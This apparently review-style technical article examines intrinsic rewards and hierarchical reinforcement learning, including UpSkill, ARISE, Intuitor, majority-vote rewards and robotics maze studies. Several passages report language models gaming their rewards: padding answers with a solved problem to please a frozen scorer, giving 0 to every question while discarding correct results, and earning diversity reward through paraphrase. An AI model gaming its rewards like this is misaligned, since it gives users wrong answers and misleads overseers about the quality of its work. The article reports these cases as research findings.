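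If two of eight answers are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer scores 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The update makes the tokens in high-scoring answers more likely. If all eight answers earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from the problem. The scores don't depend on the scale of the reward, so they would be the same if a correct answer earned 2 instead of 1.

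### A reward for distinct ways of answering

Training on correctness tends to make a model's answers more alike. This is a disadvantage if the model has several attempts and needs only one to succeed, as when a program can test each answer. The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model tries two strategies once each, and each works half the time, pass@2 is 75%. If one works 90% of the time and the other 10%, the average is still 50%, but pass@2 rises to 91%.

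Shah, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UpSkill*, adapted the idea behind DIAYN to this problem. They put a strategy number from 1 to 5 at the start of the prompt and reward the model for answers that depend on the number:

$$r_{\text{int}} = \sum_t \log \frac{p(y_t \mid x, z, y_{<t})}{\frac{1}{5}\sum_{z'} p(y_t \mid x, z', y_{<t})},$$

where $x$ is the problem, $z$ is the strategy number and $y_t$ is the token at step $t$. The formula has the same form as DADS's reward, with the next token in place of the next state. The model's total reward is the correctness reward plus this sum times a bonus coefficient.

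A model can earn this reward by changing its wording while keeping the same reasoning. Shah and colleagues observed that the strategies tended to differ in formatting or paraphrase. They tried using a separate network to compare the meanings of answers instead, but the results were negative or statistically insignificant.

The formula may encourage this. The mutual information between five labels and a whole answer can't exceed log 5, or 1.61 nats. But the formula gives all five labels equal weight at every token, even after earlier tokens have revealed which one is in use. The reward can therefore reach 1.61 nats at each token, so a strategy with its own vocabulary could receive far more reward than one that differs in a single decisive step.

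Shah and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, more mutual information guarantees a larger gain in pass@k. One is that strategies producing different text also differ in how often they succeed. Strategies that differ only in formatting violate this assumption, so the theorem doesn't cover the most obvious way to exploit the reward.

The researchers first tested UpSkill on a small network that received three digits and had to combine two of them to make the third. When trained on correctness alone, the network settled on one way of answering, and pass@1 and pass@5 were both 79.3%. Adding a mutual-information reward raised pass@5 to 89.7% but lowered pass@1 to 39.0%. The researchers capped this reward at 1 and multiplied it by 0.5, so a distinctive wrong answer could still earn 0.5.

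They then trained three language models on 2,000 school maths problems from a benchmark called GSM8K and tested them on 500 others.

| Model | Correctness reward only | With mutual-information reward |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | +3.8 | +7.0 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | +2.8 | +3.6 |
| R1-Distilled-Qwen2.5-Math, 1.5B | +5.2 | −9.8 |

*Change in pass@5 from the starting model, in percentage points.*

For Qwen, the mutual-information reward alone raised pass@5 by 5.2 points, so it can help even when training uses no correct answers. Llama's two results differ by only four problems out of 500. For both models, the researchers reported only runs in which correctness improved during training and, where they used the mutual-information reward, that reward rose well above zero. This selection probably flatters the method. Models trained with the mutual-information reward did no better on HumanEval, a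 programming benchmark, and Llama did substantially worse than before training.

### A bonus for using a stored skill

Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *ARISE*, gave a language model a library of skills that it writes itself. Each skill is a note of at most 220 characters that names a type of problem, a key insight, a short method and a check. One late example suggests using Vieta's formulas to work with the roots of a polynomial without solving it. The same network acts as manager and worker:

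1. The manager reads the problem and computes the probability of each of the ten active skills' text given that problem. It converts these into selection probabilities, and usually picks the skill with the highest one.
2. If no skill has a selection probability of at least 0.35, the worker solves the problem unaided. Otherwise, the chosen skill goes into the prompt.
3. The worker writes eight answers.
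4. The manager summarises the successful answers as a new skill. Skills that have earned less reward move to a reserve of up to 100.

A wrong answer earns 0, a correct answer that uses no skill earns 1, and a correct answer that uses a skill earns 2. The extra point depends on the task's success test, so it isn't a purely intrinsic reward. For the first 500 training steps, the model builds its skill library but doesn't use it, and there is no bonus.

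Li and colleagues tested ARISE on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad problems. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model solved 26.8% of them after ARISE training, compared with 23.9% after ordinary GRPO and 25.5% with the best of the other methods. Without the bonus, the share of attempts with a skill in the prompt fell from 73% to 31%, and accuracy fell from 28.0% to 25.7%. Li and colleagues don't explain why the full method scored 28.0% in this comparison but 26.8% in the main results, a difference about half as large as the bonus's effect on accuracy.

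The bonus doesn't require the skill to help. A skill counts as used if it is in the prompt, so a model that ignores it and solves an easy problem still earns a reward of 2. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a skill may have a high average reward only because the manager selects it for easy problems. The bonus could even favour a harmful skill. If the model solves a problem 90% of the time unaided and 60% of the time with a skill, it earns 0.9 on average without the skill and 1.2 with it.

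However, it is unclear how the bonus could affect training. The paper's argument depends on some of the eight answers to a problem using a skill and others not. But under the published selection rule, whether a skill meets the 0.35 threshold depends only on the problem and the library, so either all eight answers have a skill or none do. The rewards are then 0 and 2 with a skill, or 0 and 1 without one, and GRPO turns both pairs into the same scores. The code may differ from the description, but the rule as written doesn't explain why removing the bonus more than halved the use of skills.

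### Rewards for confidence and agreement

Checking answers requires a program or a person who knows what is correct. Several groups have tried to do without one by rewarding a model for being confident. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, introduced a method called Intuitor, whose only reward is "self-certainty":

$$r_{\text{int}} = -\frac{1}{T\,|V|}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{j \in V}\log\big(|V|\,p_t(j)\big),$$

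where $T$ is the number of tokens in the answer, $V$ is the vocabulary and $p_t(j)$ is the probability of token $j$ at step $t$. The reward is zero if every token is equally likely, and it grows as the model rules tokens out. With a vocabulary of four tokens, probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give 0.43 nats, while 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give 2.08. The correct answer appears nowhere in the formula, so a model that is confidently wrong earns as much as one that is confidently right.

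Confidence and correctness are often correlated at the start of training, and Intuitor's early results were good. Zhao and colleagues used it to train a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 7,500 maths problems. The model's accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark rose from 54.4% to 61.2%, compared with 63.6% for GRPO, which used the correct answers in training. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, Intuitor scored 15.3% and GRPO 8.5%, although neither method's training problems included code.

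Zhao and colleagues also tried computing the reward with a frozen copy of the original model. After about 100 updates, the model being trained learned to add a second, already solved problem to its answer, presumably because the copy could easily predict that text. Its answers became much longer and its accuracy collapsed. This didn't happen when the model being trained also computed the reward, and they concluded that updating the scorer along with the model prevents reward hacking.

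Later experiments contradict that conclusion. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*, trained three small models with Intuitor, and all three improved at first and then got worse. For Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B, self-certainty kept rising while accuracy on the validation problems fell to zero. Updating the scorer may prevent one way of exploiting the reward, but it doesn't make confidence a reliable measure of correctness.

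Lu and colleagues proposed a more selective reward, which sorts the tokens in each answer by certainty, compares answers at several points in this ranking, and gives a reward of 1 only to an answer that beats at least three quarters of the others. A model therefore can't earn the reward with just a few very confident passages. On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, average accuracy over 12 benchmarks rose from 24.0% to 39.2% by the end of training, compared with 34.5% for Intuitor at its best checkpoint. Finding that checkpoint required correct answers to the validation problems, which partly defeats the purpose of training without them. The new method also beat GRPO trained with correct answers, which scored 36.1%. It is hard to see why rewarding confidence would work better than rewarding correct answers, so the GRPO run may have been poorly tuned. On the Llama model, GRPO did better than the new method.

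A related method rewards agreement. The model answers the same question several times, and every answer that matches the most common one earns a reward of 1. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) describes a version that recounts the votes as the model changes. If a model gives the right answer 60% of the time, training on the majority vote can raise that towards 100%, but if the 60% answer is wrong, training can eliminate the right one. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) states as a theorem that a majority-vote reward drives the model towards whichever answer it was already most likely to give.

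A model can also make its answers agree by giving the same answer to every question. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an example from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model at training step 846. On two questions, one about preparing a sugar solution and one about the maximum speed of a wheel, the model derived the correct results, 68.4 grams and τ₀/k, in its working. It then gave 0 as its final answer to both and earned the full reward, because all its other attempts also ended in 0. Through training on this reward, the model had learned to discard correct results that it could still derive.

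He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, compared many rewards based on confidence or agreement and found the same rise and fall in all of them. They argue that these rewards "sharpen" the model's initial preferences and don't add knowledge. The timing of the collapse depended mainly on how well the model's initial confidence matched correctness, not on engineering choices. They found it safer to train briefly on a small set of problems, which avoided collapse even when all the model's initial preferences were wrong. According to *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026), there is still no settled account of when training without correct answers works.

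ARISE's reward prevents the simplest forms of these collapses. A model that answered 0 to every question would earn nothing on almost all of them, whatever skill was in its prompt. UpSkill gives only partial protection, because it adds its bonus to the correctness reward and so also rewards distinctive wrong answers. But making the bonus conditional on correctness requires a way to check answers, and the confidence and agreement rewards were meant to avoid that requirement.

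### Skills inside a sequence model

In UpSkill and ARISE, the model keeps one strategy or skill for the whole answer, so no manager chains skills together. In the Google study *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) came closer to the kind of hierarchy used in robotics. They asked whether a network trained only to predict the next action also learns longer skills that a manager could use.

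The tasks were to visit coloured locations in a given order while avoiding walls, either in a grid world or with a simulated four-legged robot. The researchers trained sequence models from scratch on recordings of expert agents, without rewards or subgoal labels. In the grid world, a simple classifier could identify the current subgoal from the network's internal activity.

The researchers then froze the network and trained a second one, the "metacontroller", to steer the first by modifying its activity halfway through its layers. The metacontroller can keep the same modification for many steps or switch to a new one. It learned to switch almost exactly when the expert moved on to the next subgoal, so each modification worked as a skill such as "go to blue". During this stage, the metacontroller had access to the whole recording, including later steps.

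For new tasks, a manager replaced the part of the metacontroller that used information from later in the sequence. The manager learned by reinforcement learning which modification to apply, while the frozen network chose the individual movements. The new tasks had longer sequences of subgoals, in orders unseen in training, and the agent earned a single reward for completing the whole sequence. When the pretrained network chose its own actions, it succeeded about once in a million attempts, too rarely for GRPO to learn anything. The agent with the manager reached a high success rate in both environments, while all the comparison methods still failed after a million episodes.

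An agent that had to choose a new modification at every step also started with a fairly high success rate but didn't improve, which suggests that longer skills made credit assignment easier. When the researchers trained the metacontroller and the sequence model together, the metacontroller usually switched once at the beginning and never again. Freezing the lower level prevented this collapse, which is the same kind that occurs in option-critic.

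The result supports hierarchy but not intrinsic reward, because the skills came from predicting expert behaviour and the manager learned from the task reward alone. The networks were not language models, and the researchers had built the tasks out of subgoals that the experts were already pursuing. Kobayashi and colleagues advise caution for this reason, and suggest future work on reasoning in language models.

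### What published accounts of training support

Some current language-model agents complete long tasks, but published accounts don't show that intrinsic rewards or learned hierarchies are the reason. He et al. attribute the strong results of DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3 in mathematics, coding and science to reinforcement learning with verified answers. They present rewards that don't require correct answers as a possible way to extend that approach. Kobayashi et al. note that reinforcement learning in DeepSeek-R1 acted directly on the model's output, without a manager acting on its internal activity.

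These accounts don't rule out a role for intrinsic rewards in later agents, because they cover models from 2025 and developers may use methods they haven't published. The experiments with UpSkill, ARISE and Intuitor don't settle the question either, because they used models with at most 14 billion parameters, mostly on single maths or programming problems. ARISE's answers to competition problems averaged about 2,900 tokens, which is long if every token counts as a decision, but its manager made only one choice per answer.

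## Does the combination give robust long-horizon behaviour?

A manager that makes one choice per task, as ARISE's does, never has to recover from a failed skill or start the next one from an awkward position. On a long task, an agent may have to do both many times. Its behaviour is robust if it still succeeds when

- researchers repeat the training with different random seeds
- the starting point or the layout changes
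- irrelevant objects or events appear, such as a noisy television
- the task is longer than any it trained on.

An average success rate can hide a lack of robustness. An average of 50% could mean that each trained agent succeeds in half its attempts, or that half the agents always succeed and the rest never do.

### How errors compound

Suppose a task requires 20 skills in a row and a single failure ruins it. If each skill works 95% of the time and failures are independent, the agent completes the task with probability

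$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36.$$

If each skill succeeds 99% of the time, the task success rate rises to 82%. To reach 90%, each skill must succeed about 99.5% of the time.

If failures do no lasting damage and the agent can detect them and retry once, a skill that works on 95% of attempts succeeds 99.75% of the time, and the agent completes all 20 skills about 95% of the time.

The calculation also assumes that a skill works equally well wherever it starts. In a chain, each skill starts where the previous one stopped, which may be somewhere the agent has never practised it. If that lowers each skill's success rate from 99% to 80%, the agent completes 20 skills only about 1% of the time. Failures can also cluster in the same runs, so that the chain succeeds more often than the calculation predicts. If they all come from a sensor fault that ruins 5% of runs, the other 95% succeed. Researchers have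 to test the whole chain to find out how reliable it is.

### The argument for the approach

The case for combining hierarchy with intrinsic rewards rests on five premises:

1. Long tasks divide into parts that an agent can reuse.
2. Intrinsic rewards lead the agent to find those parts.
3. The agent can chain the parts reliably.
4. Choosing among the parts takes less data than learning the task with a flat agent.
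5. The resulting behaviour survives changes in the environment.

The whole approach works only if all five conditions hold. If the agent doesn't learn the right skills from intrinsic rewards, a hierarchy can still help, but someone has to supply those skills.

### Finding reusable parts

Klissarov and colleagues compare skills to subroutines in a computer program. A programmer with unlimited time and only one program to write might do best in assembly language, which gives precise control of the hardware. Most programmers use higher-level languages and libraries because they can reuse the pieces. Skills are also useful because the agent can reuse them. If discovering a set of skills takes 10 million steps and the set saves 1 million steps per task, the agent needs ten tasks to recover the steps used for discovery.

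Many tasks seem to have reusable parts. Abbasfar, Azimmohseni and Rohban (2026), in *Learning Transferable Skills using Goal-Conditioned Bisimulation*, give the example of a four-legged robot in a maze, which only needs to be able to move in four directions, whatever the layout. Harvey, Nangue Tasse and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Hierarchical Skill Discovery*, looked for such parts in unlabelled recordings of Craftax and Minecraft. Their method cuts the recordings into skills, then uses a grammar to combine them into larger skills. In a proof of concept, these hierarchies made learning on later tasks faster and more stable.

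The parts of a task can still depend on each other. In Montezuma's Revenge, opening an easy door can use up a key that the agent needs for the final room. Many test tasks have clear parts because researchers built them that way, so results on them are weak evidence of how agents would perform on tasks that nobody designed.

There is less evidence that agents can discover these skills through intrinsic rewards. Harvey and colleagues' skills came from recorded behaviour, not from intrinsic rewards. Henaff, Fujimoto and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Option Learning in High-Throughput Environments*, trained a hierarchical agent called SOL on 30 billion frames of NetHack, and it did significantly better than flat agents. But in most of their experiments, they gave SOL an intrinsic reward function for each skill, so it had to learn how to carry out the skills but not which ones it needed.

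*From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities* (2025) offers better evidence of skill discovery. Its method, URSA, learned varied ways of moving on a real four-legged robot, and could do so without a person defining how the skills should differ. This is impressive because every trial on a real robot takes time and risks damage. But a long task requires more than different ways of walking.

### Joining the parts

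SOL's design shows how hard it is to train skills that stay stable and also work well together. When the manager stops a skill, the skill's training target is the reward it has earned so far plus its own estimate of what it would have earned by continuing. Because this target doesn't depend on what the next skill does, the skill's objective doesn't change whenever the manager or another skill improves, which makes learning more stable.

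It also means that a skill gets no credit for leaving the agent in a good position for the next one. Training a skill to collect gold can teach the agent to avoid places with no gold nearby, but not to finish near the stairs. SOL partly makes up for this by training each skill from the states where other skills leave the agent, so the training covers the positions where the skill will be used.

*What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (2026) tested chains on a real robot that had to put fruit in the right places. In the hierarchical systems, the planner was a vision-language model and the worker was a vision-language-action model, which turns images and instructions into movements. The flat system used only the worker.

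| System | Fruits placed correctly |
|---|---|
| Best hierarchy | 12 of 15 |
| Simple hierarchy | 9 of 15 |
| No planner | 3 of 15 |

*Totals over five trials.*

Hierarchy clearly helped, and so did choosing its components carefully. But the best system placed only 12 of 15 fruits, or 80%. If placements were independent, it would place three fruits in a row about half the time and 20 in a row about 1% of the time. The sample is also very small, and the skills didn't come from intrinsic rewards, so the result supports hierarchy but not its combination with intrinsic rewards.

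### Why hierarchy helped a simulated ant

The premise that researchers have tested most carefully is that hierarchical agents need less data. Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019) asked in *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?* whether these agents collect better experience or learn more from the same experience.

The experiments used four tasks with a simulated ant. Two were the U-shaped corridor and the large block from the first HIRO experiments. In the other two, the ant had to push a small block to a target, with and without a maze. Each agent trained for 10 million steps, and the researchers averaged the results over five seeds. Flat agents made almost no progress. The best hierarchical agent was HIRO, with a manager that set a new subgoal every 10 steps.

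Those 10 steps set both HIRO's training horizon and its exploration horizon, which Nachum and colleagues varied separately. The training horizon is the number of steps covered by each of the manager's training records. The exploration horizon is how long the agent keeps a subgoal while it collects experience. In the corridor and the large-block task, HIRO needed a training horizon longer than one step, but lengthening it further had no clear benefit. A longer exploration horizon tended to help in every task except the corridor. HIRO often made some progress even when the manager changed the subgoal at every step, so its advantage couldn't be fully explained by long intervals between decisions.

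The researchers then trained a flat "shadow" agent alongside HIRO, taking 30% of its training data from HIRO's experience and the rest from its own. The shadow agent could choose only individual joint movements, so it should have done worse than HIRO if subgoals made it easier to learn from experience. It did slightly worse in the corridor and about as well in the other three tasks.

To do this well, the shadow agent needed multi-step rewards, which means it added up the rewards from several steps (three worked best) before relying on its estimate of later rewards. A flat agent with multi-step rewards but none of HIRO's experience made almost no progress. The shadow agent therefore benefited from the places HIRO had visited, and it could learn from them without a manager.

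Nachum and colleagues also designed two ways to explore without a hierarchy:

- Explore & Exploit trains one flat policy on the task reward and another to reach random goals. At regular intervals, the agent picks the goal-reaching policy with a probability of 20% and the task policy with a probability of 80%.
- Switching Ensemble trains five flat policies on the task reward and picks one at random at regular intervals.

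Explore & Exploit performed about as well as HIRO except when the ant had to push the small block through a maze. Switching Ensemble also performed about as well as HIRO, except on the large-block task. Nachum and colleagues concluded that most of hierarchy's benefit in these tasks came from better exploration.

Explore & Exploit still rewards one policy for reaching goals, but Switching Ensemble has neither a manager nor an intrinsic reward, and it was competitive in three of the four tasks. In those tasks, neither hierarchy nor intrinsic reward was necessary for competitive performance. These agents weren't flat in the simplest sense, though, because each had several policies, and performance fell when the researchers merged an agent's separate networks into one.

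The study has important limits. The manager always made decisions at fixed intervals, and its subgoals were changes in the ant's horizontal position, which Nachum and colleagues chose by hand because they suited the tasks. They didn't test whether the skills transferred to other tasks. They also warned that other hierarchical designs or tasks with sparser rewards might give different results.

### Learning without exploration

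Hierarchy seems to help with more than exploration. Zhou and Kao (2025), in *Flattening Hierarchies with Policy Bootstrapping*, point out that hierarchical methods also do well in offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from a fixed dataset and can't try new actions during training. In a large ant maze, a hierarchical method called HIQL succeeded 91% of the time, compared with 16% for a flat method that learned its values in a similar way.

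Discounting makes it hard to compare actions when the goal is far away. Suppose γ is 0.99 and a wrong move costs the agent two steps. If the goal is 500 steps away, the correct move is worth 0.00657 and the wrong one 0.00644. An error of 0.001 in either estimate could easily reverse their order. If the worker has a subgoal 25 steps away, the values are 0.778 and 0.762, and the gap is more than 100 times as large.

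Zhou and Kao tested this explanation by training a flat policy with action values based on subgoals. Its success rate in the large ant maze was 55%, well above 16% but below the 90% for a comparable version of HIQL. They attributed the rest of the gap to the training examples. A recorded action is usually a good way to reach a state soon after it in the same recording, but may be a poor way to reach a distant goal. HIQL's worker trains only on nearby states, so more of its examples contain good actions.

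Their own method, SAW, uses subgoals during training but produces a single flat policy:

1. It learns a value function that estimates how close each state is to each goal.
2. It trains a helper policy to reach nearby states.
3. It trains the final policy to reach distant goals, partly by imitating what the helper would do to reach a state further along the recording.

The final policy gives more weight to the helper's advice when the nearby state $w$ is closer to the final goal $g$. The weight is $e^{\beta A}$, where $A = V(w,g) - V(s,g)$ is the increase in value and $\beta$ is a constant unrelated to the bonus coefficient. With $\beta = 3$, the weight is 4.5 if the value rises by 0.5 and 0.22 if it falls by 0.5.

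| Task | SAW | HIQL | Best other flat method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, large maze | 90% | 91% | 83% |
| Ant, giant maze | 73% | 65% | 16% |
| Ant, giant maze, from images | 10% | 6% | 47% |
| Humanoid, large maze | 46% | 49% | 24% |
| Humanoid, giant maze | 35% | 12% | 3% |
| Robot arm, three cubes | 4% | 3% | 4% |

*Success rates, averaged over eight seeds, or four for images.*

The giant humanoid maze can take up to 3,000 steps, so SAW's result there is strong evidence that an agent can act over a long horizon without a manager. But SAW still depends on subgoals during training, so Zhou and Kao removed the hierarchy only from the finished agent. A 35% success rate is also far from reliable, and neither SAW nor HIQL could handle three cubes.

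Park, Frans and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, tested whether flat agents simply need more data. They used up to a billion recorded steps, about 1,000 times as many as usual. In three of the four tasks, a robot arm had to rearrange eight cubes or solve a button puzzle, of which there were two. In the fourth, a humanoid had to cross a giant maze. Standard flat methods often stopped improving well short of full success. All of them failed completely with eight cubes, although more data generally helped when there were only two. Neither longer training nor a network with 591 million parameters solved the problem.

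They found two separate difficulties. One is that errors build up when an agent updates its values one step at a time, because each estimate is based on the next one. If every update adds an error of 0.01 in the same direction, the total over 512 steps is about 5.1, compared with 0.08 if each update covers 64 steps. In a simple task where the agent had to memorize a long sequence of correct actions, one-step updates produced much larger value errors than 64-step updates.

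The other difficulty is that a flat policy has to learn the right immediate action for every distant goal. A manager can split this problem into choosing a subgoal and reaching it. Multi-step updates greatly improved a flat agent on many of the tasks, which fits the findings from 2019. With eight cubes, however, it was hard to get any success without a hierarchical policy.

Park and colleagues combined the two solutions in a method called SHARSA. It learns which subgoals tend to occur in the data, samples several of them, and picks the one with the highest estimated value. A worker then imitates recorded actions that lead to that subgoal. SHARSA and a close variant were the only methods to make real progress on all four tasks, but no method mastered them all, even with a billion steps of data.

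These results show that hierarchy can help with more than exploration, at least when an agent learns from a fixed dataset. They don't show that intrinsic rewards can find the necessary skills, because scripts had already produced millions of examples of useful behaviour, such as picking up cubes and putting them down. SHARSA wasn't compared with SAW, so it is unclear whether subgoals used only during training would be enough for eight cubes.

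### A search task with conflicting numbers

In *Hierarchical Soft Actor-Critic for Sparse-Reward Long-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, Elashaal, Hfaiedh and colleagues (2026) trained a hierarchy with an intrinsic reward for reaching subgoals. In a simulated drone search, the manager chose one of four goals every 30 steps: explore an area, search a specific location, track an object or return to base. Across 1,000 training episodes, the hierarchical agent succeeded 50.9% of the time, compared with 28.7% for a flat agent using the same basic algorithm. On separate test data, the hierarchical agent succeeded 40% of the time and the flat agent 30%. The hierarchical agent took 879 steps in the test, compared with 8,054 for the flat agent, but it searched less of the area.

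The published numbers conflict, which weakens this apparent support for the combination. The only positive reward the paper lists is 100 for reaching the target, which ends the episode, yet the hierarchical agent's reported average reward is over 421,000. Elashaal and colleagues also say that this agent needed only 0.4 million training steps, compared with 4.8 million for the flat agent. But they give the hierarchical agent's episode length as 4,253 steps. If that length was typical, 1,000 episodes would take about 4.3 million steps, so the claimed saving in data is doubtful.

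The task is also easier than it sounds, because the agent's observations include the target's position. People chose the four goals, so even a clean result would be evidence only that rewards for reaching subgoals help, not that rewards for discovering them do.

### Changed layouts, damage and distractions

Changing the layout can reveal that an agent has learned a route instead of a general skill. Abbasfar and colleagues describe this problem in HILP, an offline method. Like METRA, HILP rewards each skill for moving in one direction through a learned map on which distance is measured in steps. Those distances depend on where the walls are, so the agent can earn more reward by learning the detours in its training maze, which may be useless in another.

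Abbasfar and colleagues tried to prevent this by limiting what each skill can observe. They first train a network to treat two journeys as similar if they require similar actions. For journeys $i$ and $j$, the distance $d$ satisfies

$$d_{ij} = \lVert a_i - a_j \rVert + \gamma\, d'_{ij},$$

where $a_i$ and $a_j$ are the next actions and $d'_{ij}$ is the distance between the journeys one step later. Two walks east along identical corridors have a distance of 0, even if the corridors are in different parts of the maze. If only the second actions differ, by 1, the distance is γ.

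The method uses this measure to build a new map, then identifies states in which the same actions have similar effects. The skill's policy receives only this information, not the full state. For instance, it can detect open floor ahead but should be unable to identify a particular corridor. Abbasfar and colleagues report that skills from a single training layout worked in new mazes and outperformed existing offline methods. This is encouraging evidence that discovered skills can transfer to new layouts, but the experiments covered only simulated mazes. Hiding the full state could also hurt performance if a task depends on a detail that the method discards.

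Changing the starting point has exposed similar problems. In GenDa's tests, METRA's humanoid skills almost stopped working when researchers moved the start, but GenDa recovered much of the lost performance.

A real robot's body can change too. URSA was tested on whether its collection of walking skills could help a damaged robot keep moving. It did better than every alternative in five of nine simulated damage scenarios and three of five real ones. A varied set of skills can therefore provide useful backups, though not in every case.

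The best-designed tests of how agents handle distractions and longer tasks use skills that people chose. *Generalizable Hierarchical Skill Learning via Object-Centric Representation* (2025) describes a robot arm that trained on three tasks, such as taking a block out of a drawer and putting a toy in a box. The researchers then moved the objects, added extra cups and toys, and asked the robot to prepare tea, which required a long new sequence of familiar skills. Two of the distracting objects were identical to ones the robot had handled in training, so it couldn't succeed just by repeating what it did in training. Researchers rarely test discovered skills this way on real hardware.

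Even robustness to random seeds is uncertain. Nachum and colleagues used five seeds, Park and colleagues used four for most experiments, and Elashaal and colleagues say only that they used several. A method that fails in 20% of training runs has a 33% chance of showing no failures in five runs.

Researchers have hardly measured whether agents with discovered skills can recover after a skill fails, cope with several changes at once, or keep working for hours without a reset. They also rarely run enough trials to detect uncommon failures. For an agent to complete a chain of 20 skills 90% of the time, each skill can fail only about 0.5% of the time. Showing with 95% confidence that one skill's failure rate is below 0.5% takes about 600 trials in a row without a failure.
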